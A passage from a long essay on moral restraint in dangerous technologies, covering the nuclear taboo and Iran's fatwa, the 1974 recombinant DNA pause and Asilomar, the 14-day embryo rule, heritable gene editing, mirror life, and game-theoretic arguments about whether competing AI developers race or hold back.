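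Later experiments confirm that the aversion is weak but suggest that it is not fixed. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino found that people in Britain, France and Israel also showed considerable support for nuclear strikes, with Israelis the most willing. In *Still Taboo?* (2021), Koch and Wells found that support fell when people read vivid details of the weapon's effects. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Carpenter and Montgomery repeated the conventional bombing version of the Iran experiment and found less support for the attack when they also raised the ethics and law of attacking civilians. Many people apparently have moral objections that they apply only when reminded of them.

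The survey experiments do not refute Tannenwald, whose argument is mainly about leaders. Unlike a survey respondent, a president has to give the order and deal with the allies afterwards. But the experiments make it doubtful that public revulsion alone would stop a president who believed a nuclear strike would save American soldiers.

The United States went to war with Iran in 2026 without using nuclear weapons. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in December that an American nuclear attack was unrealistic, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Аракчи не верит в возможность применения США ядерного оружия против Ирана* (2026). His confidence fits Tannenwald's account, since Iran has no nuclear weapons to deter such an attack. But the war was an easy test of the taboo. Conventional strikes killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day, so nuclear weapons would have added little.

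### Churches and the ban treaty

Jonas thought only the sacred could supply a veto that did not depend on calculating danger. Churches have tried to apply such a veto to nuclear weapons. In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the US Catholic bishops condemned attacks on civilian populations and said they could see no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war, however limited. Following Pope John Paul II, they accepted deterrence on strict conditions, as a step towards disarmament. The compromise was uneasy because a threat deters only if the enemy thinks it might be carried out, and the bishops had condemned the most obvious ways of carrying it out.

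Pope Francis withdrew the concession in 2017, when he condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as the threat to use them. In Hiroshima two years later, he called possession immoral. By then the Cold War had been over for nearly three decades and no nuclear power was close to giving up its weapons, so it was hard to keep describing deterrence as a step towards disarmament.

In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Its members may not develop, test, make, own or use nuclear weapons, or threaten to use them. The preamble mentions the suffering of survivors and calls any use of the weapons abhorrent to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". The Vatican was among the first to ratify the treaty. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries joined, nor did any NATO member. The Netherlands, the only NATO member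 at the negotiations, cast the single vote against. The United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join.

Nearly all of the treaty's members had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the new prohibition stopped no existing programme. Its supporters hope that it will gradually make the weapons shameful to own. That stigma could influence a democracy whose voters or banks care about it, but it gives little protection from a government that cares more about its survival than its reputation.

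### Iran's fatwa under attack

Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader from 1989, had the power to impose a religious ban on a country that might otherwise have built the bomb. *War, sanctions, talks* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, says his fatwa, a ruling on Islamic law, forbade all weapons of mass destruction. *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (Isfahani, 2026) argues that it only ever banned their use. Isfahani opposes the Iranian government and wants another attack on it, so he has a motive to play down the ban. But if he is right, Iran could have built a bomb as a deterrent without breaking the ruling, much as the American bishops allowed their own country to keep its bombs in 1983.

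Iran did not build a nuclear weapon under Khamenei, and American intelligence agencies judged in early 2025 that he had not authorised one. But by then Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what ordinary power stations need and close to weapons grade. Iran might have stopped there because its government sincerely considered the bomb sinful, or because it wanted the bargaining power of being close to a bomb without provoking an attack.

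Israel and the United States struck Iran anyway in June 2025, and another war began with the strikes of 28 February 2026 that killed Khamenei. The obvious test of the fatwa is whether Iran raced to build a bomb between the two attacks. It apparently did not, but Press TV says the 2025 strikes had destroyed its enrichment facilities, so it may not have been able to.

Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him a week after his death, and nobody has seen Mojtaba in public since, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026). In July, state television still praised Khamenei's fatwa against nuclear weapons (Press TV, *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons*, 2026). By autumn there was open pressure to drop it. Isfahani reports that on 30 October a leading Friday preacher called a revision of nuclear doctrine "a national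 demand". *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that a senior general said Islamic rulings on the subject could change.

In an interview broadcast on 7 December, Araghchi said that the fatwa no longer existed, according to the Indian news outlets Akila News (2026) and Patrika (*अमेरिका-इजरायल पर ईरान का बड़ा आरोप*, 2026). Press TV's summary of the same interview mentions the fatwa but not that it had ended. Araghchi's claim makes some sense in Shia practice, where believers normally follow a living scholar and a dead scholar's rulings need a living authority to uphold them. Mojtaba Khamenei could reissue the ban, but there is no report that he has.

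The fatwa was weak because it depended on one man. By killing him, Iran's enemies removed the authority behind a ban they wanted Iran to keep. Akila News reports that Araghchi still thinks an agreement with Washington could ensure that Iran never builds a bomb. Such an agreement would outlast its signatories if both sides kept to it, but Araghchi said the United States had already broken two agreements.

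Iran's limit on the range of its missiles also failed to hold. According to Isfahani, Iran reaffirmed the limit of 2,000 kilometres days before the war, and on 20 March fired two missiles towards the base at Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away. Iran denied the launch. The limit had no religious authority behind it, so its failure suggests that any limit a government sets for itself is fragile when the government fears losing a war.

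### How far moral conviction limited building and use

Far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than people once expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and there are nine today. This is mostly due to arrangements consistent with the Franck Report, chiefly inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American promises to defend countries such as Japan and West Germany also reduced their need for their own bombs. Treaties between Washington and Moscow helped to reduce the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Negotiators acted partly for moral reasons, but the agreements lasted because each side could check on the other and expected to be safer.

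Those limits are now weaker. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and in October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered American testing to resume. Public feeling played a larger part in the older ban on tests in the atmosphere. Fallout from tests such as Castle Bravo alarmed people around the world, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test only underground. But parents who worried about radioactive milk were also protecting their own children, and the three governments kept designing new bombs.

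Moral conviction deserves more credit for limiting the use of nuclear weapons. Deterrence is enough to explain why nuclear powers have not used them against each other. Aversion to the weapons made it politically harder to use them against countries that could not retaliate, and Eisenhower and Dulles felt this pressure even though they wanted to be rid of it. How much the aversion contributed is uncertain, because American presidents usually had conventional weapons that could achieve the same military aims. It would matter most in a war that a president was losing, but judging by the surveys, about half the public might then be ready to abandon it.

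## Biotechnology: moratoria and fixed limits on research

Biologists have been more successful than the atomic scientists at persuading their colleagues to hold back, though they usually asked for less. In 1974 a small group of them got laboratories around the world to put off certain genetic experiments. That was a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to give people time to learn something before they decide, ideally with stated conditions for ending it. Biologists also work under fixed limits, which suit questions that more evidence will not settle and which nobody may cross however useful an experiment would be.

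### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they call recombinant DNA. A bacterium that takes in this DNA can copy it every time it divides. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in mice and hamsters. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories use constantly and that lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put the genes into bacteria, but he could not be sure that he and his staff were safe, so he stopped the work.

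By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had given *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They asked only that scientists think carefully before working with ordinary animal DNA.

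Berg and colleagues wanted the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. An international meeting early the next year would review the matter. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Cohen and Boyer both signed, so those calling for the pause included some of the researchers who were furthest ahead.

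The National Library of Medicine calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it, although many scientists protested. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so the claim can only mean that no violation came to light. The pause was fairly easy to accept because it covered a small part of the field, it lasted about seven months, and the first people an accident would have harmed were the researchers themselves.

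### Matching containment to risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that most recombinant DNA research should resume under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out the principle that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and describes four levels of containment.

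| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Gloves; lower air pressure inside the room; bacteria that grow poorly outside a laboratory |
| High | Airlocks; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste; rigorously tested bacteria that grow only in the laboratory |

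The meeting's most useful idea was to use weakened bacteria that cannot live outside the laboratory. Gloves and airlocks fail when people get careless, but these bacteria are much less dangerous if they escape. The participants still wanted to defer a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs. They expected their estimates of risk to be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they set strict standards and planned to revise them as they learned more.

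The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of this research, turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976. For one class of experiments, these required strains of *E. coli* so weak that only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Johnson explains in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982) that the guidelines were not law. They bound researchers with federal money, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills, including one for a total moratorium, but passed none.

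NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without permission. NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted his chances of new ones for three years, according to the bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who wrote the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, the agency's director at the time. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had objected that an agency should not regulate the research it pays for. He was right that this created a conflict of interest, but paying for the research also allowed NIH to enforce the guidelines.

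NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted research with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of studies used. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary, but in February 1982 the NIH advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

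*Splicing Life* (1982), a report by the President's Commission, the US government's bioethics advisers, observed that nobody could prove the research either dangerous or safe, so the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof. Researchers at first had to show that an experiment was safe, but by 1982 the burden for most experiments had shifted to opponents, who had to show danger. The lack of any known injury from an organism made with the new techniques was a good reason for the change, although many of the people who judged the evidence also wanted to do the research.

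Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed the research by two or three years at most. He thinks the caution was reasonable because in 1975 scientists had no firm basis for estimating the danger. In his view, the main fault was that the 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, so a proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them.

Fredrickson also notes that by restricting experiments, the rules made it harder to measure the risks. To find out whether bacteria carrying the genes of a tumour virus can infect animals, someone has to make such bacteria, which the 1974 letter had asked everyone not to do. The planners of Castle Bravo faced a similar conflict between learning about a danger and avoiding it, but unlike them, the biologists could do their experiment in a sealed room.

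### What Asilomar left out

The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), says that Asilomar dealt with "the means, not the ends". Participants discussed accidents, but not whether anyone should alter human genes or what would happen if someone deliberately misused the techniques. Susan Wright, who wrote a history of early gene cloning, argues in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. She thinks they designed the meeting to support a decision NIH had already made in favour of voluntary safety controls.

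Weiner and Wright both criticize the meeting, but its narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* describes how fragile the agreement was. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, by then opposed both the pause and any declaration by the meeting. The immunologist Niels Jerne might have strengthened that side, but he apparently missed the meeting through illness.

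Weapons were already covered by a separate treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). In 1982 the NIH committee relied on the convention when it voted against adding a ban on recombinant weapons to its guidelines. But the Soviet Union, which had joined the convention, was secretly running a large biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering. A ban in the NIH guidelines would not have stopped it. Containment rules that protect people from careless scientists give little protection from a government that wants the dangerous organism.

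Walters thinks scientists won public confidence by warning of the danger before anyone was hurt. An article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that such self-regulation wins acquiescence for a while but eventually produces distrust. Both may be right, since people can trust scientists to prevent accidents without trusting them to decide what the research is for.

### Turning "playing God" into questions for policy

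Five years later, religious leaders asked what genetic engineering should be used for. On 16 June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent living organisms made by genetic engineering. Four days later the heads of three national associations, one Protestant, one Jewish and one Catholic, wrote to President Carter. They warned that "those who would play God will be tempted as never before", and that a new life form might be impossible to recall. They asked who would decide what was good for humanity, who would benefit, and whether profit should determine the use of new forms of life. They wanted the government to work out what oversight was necessary, but did not ask for a ban.

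The President's Commission took up the request and asked the three organisations to name scholars who could explain what was wrong with playing God. The scholars answered that genetic engineering raised questions of responsibility, but that people were not usurping a power they should not have. They saw humans as co-creators with God who had a duty to use their abilities for human benefit.

The Commission then went through the possible meanings of the phrase, much as Simons did forty years later. If playing God means interfering with nature, then prescribing glasses is playing God. If it means crossing the lines between species, so is breeding mules. The meaning that survived was that people lack the knowledge and wisdom to handle the consequences of what they can do, which is also Jonas's complaint. The Commission thought this too important to dismiss but not enough to justify a prohibition.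 It sorted the uses of gene splicing roughly as follows:

- Treatments that change only the patient's own body cells can go through the same kind of review as other new treatments.
- Changes that a patient's children would inherit need especially close scrutiny and stringent tests on animals.
- Enhancing healthy people is problematic because nobody can draw a clear line between treatment and enhancement, so one could lead to the other.
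- Creatures that are partly human raise serious moral questions, including whether people would use them as slaves, but nobody would be able to make them in the foreseeable future.

The Commission also wanted an oversight body that was not dominated by scientists and was independent of the agencies funding the research. It got part of this when the NIH committee, which had included more members of the public since 1978, took on the review of human gene therapy. But NIH, which funded such research, still ran the committee. A working group under Walters wrote the questions that researchers had to answer, and doctors carried out the first authorised experiment in 1990.

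In this case a religious concern did become a reason, then a set of questions, and finally a procedure that an institution applied. The Commission acknowledged that some people object to genetic manipulation as such, and that for them weighing risks against benefits "makes little sense because actions, not consequences, are at issue". But this objection was largely lost in the process, since nearly all the questions that reached the review committee were about consequences and consent.

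In June 1983 a group of clergy tried to restore the outright prohibition with a resolution against altering human genes. It stated that no individual or group could claim the right to make such decisions for the rest of the species. But according to the Washington Post's *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* (1983), some of the religious leaders' comments suggested that they did not fully agree with the wording. Rabbi Wolfe Kelman said only that tampering with God's creation "must be very carefully circumscribed", which is close to what the Commission had recommended.

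### The 14-day rule

The debate over research on human embryos was mainly about the embryo's moral status, not safety. After the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, doctors had embryos in the laboratory that nobody would implant. Some people believed that an embryo was a human being from fertilisation and that research that destroyed it was therefore killing. Others considered it a cluster of cells with no claim to protection. The British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy.

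The committee asked "how it is right to treat the human embryo" (quoted in the New Statesman, 2000), without trying to settle when a person begins to exist. It concluded that an embryo deserved some protection, but not absolute protection. According to Hansard (1984), the record of the British Parliament, the committee's main recommendations would let scientists do research on embryos only with a licence, and only up to the 14th day after fertilisation.

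The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14 day rule* explains why the limit was set at day 14. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, appears at about two weeks. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it one definite individual. It is also far too early for an embryo to feel pain. The committee was clear that an embryo does not suddenly acquire moral status on day 14. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the limit to an earlier American government report, from 1979, which never became law in the United States.

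The 14-day limit on embryo research was practical, even though embryos develop gradually, because an inspector can check an embryo's age but not its moral status. The fixed limit also kept scientists from arguing that their experiment was important enough to continue for a few more days. The UK Parliament put the rule into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, and many other countries adopted a version of it.

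The New Statesman complains that the committee fudged the moral question, and contrasts Britain with Germany and Ireland, where doctors could fertilise only as many eggs as they could implant. That made fertility treatment less efficient but left no spare embryos to argue over. Someone who believes an embryo is a person has good reason to prefer the German rule because, on that view, the British rule permits killing a person on day 13. The British rule's achievement was political, in that people who disagreed completely about embryos could live under it, and its supporters did not have to pretend they had discovered when life begins.

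For more than thirty years the 14-day rule prevented almost no research, because no scientist could keep an embryo alive for 14 days. Then in 2016 researchers grew embryos for 13 days. Progress Educational Trust's *The 14 day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* reports that some commentators wanted a longer limit so that researchers could study miscarriage and infertility and develop better stem cells. Warnock thought it was too soon to extend the limit and feared a backlash. Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule* reports her point that the public had had six years between her committee's report and the Act to get used to embryo research.

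Pressure to relax the limit has grown since then. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket ban on going beyond 14 days, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed a limit of 28 days. The new limit would be consistent with the original rule if the rule was meant to prevent pain, because a 28-day embryo still cannot feel any. It would not be consistent if the rule was meant to protect the embryo once it became a single individual, because that happens well before 28 days. Scientists asked for 28 days only after they were able to go past 14, which makes it harder to believe that the reasons for the limit had changed.

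### Heritable editing and cloning

A change to an embryo's genes can pass to all its descendants. In 1982, as the President's Commission noted, the Council of Europe's assembly wanted the law to recognise a right to a genetic inheritance that nobody had interfered with, with some exceptions. The Council's Oviedo Convention of 1997 turned this into a fixed limit, forbidding any intervention that aims to change the genes of a person's descendants. A 1998 protocol added a ban on cloning human beings. The convention binds only the roughly 30 countries that have ratified it. Neither Britain nor Germany signed it. Many in Britain thought its rules on embryo research were too strict, while many in Germany thought they were too permissive.

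As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being, so the limit that Kass wanted has held. It was easy to keep because few people want a copy of themselves enough to accept such a low chance of success. The scientists who made Dolly got one lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The public learned of the experiment only after the girls had been born. Scientists around the world condemned him. The Chinese government charged him with "illegal medical practices", and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*.

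In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for countries to stop births of gene-edited babies for a fixed period of perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it first gave public notice and consulted others. No worldwide moratorium followed. In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, and they repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). These organisations gave up little, since their field mainly treats patients who are already alive, and a scandal over edited babies could damage it.

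Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give three reasons for waiting at least ten years: there is little medical need, nobody has shown that editing is safe, and the ethical questions remain open. In 1982, the President's Commission had already explained much of why the medical need is small. When both parents carry the same recessive disease, each embryo has only a one in four chance of having it. IVF clinics can now test embryos and implant a healthy one, so only the few couples who cannot produce a healthy embryo need editing. One safety problem is mosaicism, in which the edit reaches only some of the embryo's cells.

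A ten-year moratorium has a clear end date, but it could expire before anyone learns how to prevent mosaicism. The end of the 1974 pause depended on a finding rather than a date, and that approach would suit this case better, at least for safety. No experiment will answer the ethical questions, however, and a moratorium that lasts until everyone agrees on them could easily become permanent.

Some companies do not intend to wait. Undark (2026) names three start-ups that had considered using edited embryos in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after about four months. In WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*, one of its founders said she was starting another company to do some of the same work faster. Preventive, which has $30 million, says it is still doing preclinical research and wants to prevent severe diseases.

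*Build-A-Baby*, in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, explains that the US Food and Drug Administration cannot review trials of embryo editing. Companies may not run such trials without FDA review. A reporter told KQED that the company Preventive was therefore looking at other countries, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. An American ban protects few children if parents can fly to a clinic abroad.

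### Mirror life

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise their targets largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape most of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check.

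In December 2024 an international group of scientists, 38 of them according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises their concern that the bacteria could evade immunity and cause disease in people, animals and plants. Some synthetic biologists had been hoping to build mirror bacteria, but according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, their enthusiasm began to fade when they discussed the goal with colleagues in other fields. Some mirror bacteria could feed themselves even in a world full of food of the wrong handedness, because some bacteria live on light, carbon dioxide and simple minerals, which have no handedness.

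Jonas's rule fits this case about as well as any, because the harm could be global and nobody could recall the organism. The case also meets the condition Sève wanted to add, since the danger follows from what biologists already know about immunity and is not simply a frightening story.

Refusing to create mirror bacteria would sacrifice little by comparison. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because they seem to last longer in the body, and mirror bacteria could produce them in bulk. But chemists can make many of these molecules without a living mirror cell. The United Nations' scientific advisers rate the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high", in a brief quoted by UNU, the UN's university. The obvious limit would therefore allow mirror molecules but prohibit self-replicating mirror life.

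The researchers closest to the subject disagreed in *Nature* in September 2025 about where the red lines should go, as *Mirror Life* (2025) reports. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would be very useful for making drugs but also a large step towards a mirror cell. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, expects that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's advisers found in March 2026 that this ability was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

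No worldwide rule yet forbids work on mirror life. Participants at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in February 2025 signed an appeal against making mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the World Health Organization advised clear red lines around self-replicating mirror organisms. But Britain's main public research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert who is disappointed that funders did not impose a moratorium at once. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments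 by scientists and funders, and regulating the key technologies later.

The 2025 appeal puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create mirror life. Scientists can safely investigate part of the risk by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, but they cannot test how a mirror bacterium would spread without making one. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist and co-author of the technical report behind the warning, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". That is a demanding requirement, since a single laboratory that disagreed could go ahead and create mirror life.

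### When the limits held

| | Recombinant DNA | 14-day rule | Heritable editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | Molecular biologists, mostly with NIH money | Licensed embryo laboratories | Many scientists with access to an IVF clinic | Nobody yet |
| How visible it was | Through colleagues, publications and grants | Inspectors could count the days | Hidden until after the twins were born | Early steps appear in journals, but the last could be secret |
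| What people gave up | Two or three years at most | Almost nothing until 2016 | Healthy children for a few couples | Cheaper production of mirror drugs |
| End condition | Better knowledge or containment | None | None in the Oviedo Convention; ten years in the 2025 proposal | Convincing evidence that the risks are not severe |
| Result so far | Pause held; guidelines mostly followed, then loosened | Held, now under pressure | Broken by 2018 | Untested |

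Whether a limit had an end condition seems to have mattered less than who would suffer if someone broke it. Berg stopped his own experiment because he and his staff might have been infected, and anyone who released a mirror bacterium would endanger themselves and everyone else. Scientists who share the danger have a selfish reason to be careful, which makes a voluntary agreement more likely to work. When someone edits an embryo, the child bears all the physical risk. Appeals to conscience are weaker in that case, so the limit depends on laws and on governments that enforce them.

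Having an end condition probably helped the 1974 moratorium, because it is easier to stop for seven months than to give up a line of work for good. Control over funding helped later, because a biologist who ignored the guidelines could lose the grants that paid for the laboratory. Preventive, by contrast, has private investors and can choose which country to work in.

The limits that held required little sacrifice, so it is hard to know how much their design helped. Nobody in 1975 expected to lose a war by waiting for Asilomar, as American officials feared they would if they refused to build the hydrogen bomb. The 1974 pause did stop experiments that several groups were already planning, but only for some months. Limits on heritable editing require people who are able and eager to do the work to wait for years or give it up, and He Jiankui went ahead anyway. Mirror life would be similar if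 a laboratory came within a year of making a mirror cell and a drug company offered to pay for it. The present statements would not bind either of them, so governments that want a limit would do better to pass it into law while nobody has much to lose.

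## Restraint among competing AI developers

The most common practical objection to restraint is that a developer with fewer scruples will overtake anyone who holds back, so the world will be no safer and the careful developer will have lost its influence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made much the same objection in 1949, when they said an American refusal to build the hydrogen bomb would stop no one else. A biologist who promises not to build a mirror cell gives up little, because nobody can build one yet, but a frontier AI company would have to give up a model it could start training next month. The company also suspects that a rival would train one anyway.

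### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each hold back or race. In this table of invented numbers, the first figure in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back, and both face the same payoffs. If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and nothing by holding back. In this prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 3, although both could have had 6 by holding back.

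The table leaves out the danger of the technology. Suppose each developer would lose 40 in a disaster, and the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent if one developer races and 15 per cent if both do. Each developer's expected loss is then 4 if one races and 6 if both do.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | −4, 4 |
| A races | 4, −4 | −3, −3 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does, because 6 is more than 4. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is a race, because A still loses slightly less by racing if B races. The outcome depends on what the developers expect of each other. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will.

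With these payoffs, however, both developers will hold back only if each puts the danger of racing alone above 5 per cent. A developer who puts it at 1 per cent values racing alone at 7.6 and will race even if its rival holds back. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster to 20 per cent instead of 15, A should hold back even if B races. In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, distinguishes an ordinary arms race from one that kills the winner too, which nobody has a selfish reason to enter.

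Verification can make restraint stable even if neither developer fears disaster. Suppose A and B agree to hold back, and each will start racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. In the first table, a cheat who escapes detection gets 8, and one caught early gets 3. Cheating therefore pays less on average than holding back if the chance of early detection is above 40 per cent. Inspectors can miss many violations, but they have to catch the others before the cheat finishes the system.

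A large lead helps only the developer who has it. If B is too far behind to build anything dangerous during A's pause, A gets a payoff of 6 for pausing and 4 for racing, and does not need to trust B. But the lead gives B no reason to hold back, and each pause shrinks it.

The race objection also assumes that coming second is terrible. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Most of Oppenheimer's committee rejected the same assumption about the hydrogen bomb because they thought atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. The assumption is more plausible for AI if the leader's models can build better models and so make the lead permanent. If only chatbot sales are at stake, a company that launches six months after its rival may still do well.

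Some people defend racing on safety grounds. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if someone else does. In that case, Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by stopping alone. But every company can claim that the outcome would be better if it led than if its rivals did, and they cannot all be right. A careful company that joins the race may also make the others go faster, which is Mowshowitz's main complaint about Anthropic.

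### When one optimist is enough

Even developers who care only about the common good can go ahead when they should not. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members can each take some step alone, and who each judge as well as possible whether it would do good. If the step is harmful, most members may see this, but it will still happen if just one of them is too optimistic.

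If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent. With twenty developers, it would be 88 per cent. To keep the chance of a mistake at 10 per cent for the group of five, each developer would have to reduce its own chance to about 2 per cent.

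AI companies read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors are not fully independent. If five companies each had a 10 per cent chance of error and always made the same mistakes, the chance that any of them erred would be only 10 per cent. But they also share a financial interest in thinking that their models are safe, which could make each company's chance of error much higher.

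Leo Szilard faced this problem six years before he petitioned against using the atomic bomb. In early 1939 he asked other physicists to withhold results suggesting that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its findings, and two German scientists soon told their government that a nuclear explosive might be possible.

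Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, under which people give weight to the judgement of others who could have acted and did not. A developer that is alone in thinking a model safe should suspect that it is mistaken. The group could also decide by vote. Giving every member a veto would instead let the most pessimistic member decide, and that member could block a useful medicine as easily as a dangerous weapon.

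If one of the five developers permanently stops this work, the chance that at least one developer wrongly goes ahead falls from 41 to 34 per cent. This reduction is worthwhile, but most of the risk remains.

### Technologies that people left alone

The race objection, that someone will build any technology that promises a large enough advantage, is not always right. Grace's essay lists many technologies that people have slowed or avoided even though somebody stood to gain, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She is struck that countries have barely tried to alter human beings genetically, even though doing so might make a country more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. Some of this restraint was unwise. In one of her examples, American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to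 the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that technological restraint is more common than people assume. People easily overlook it because a technology that nobody built leaves few traces.

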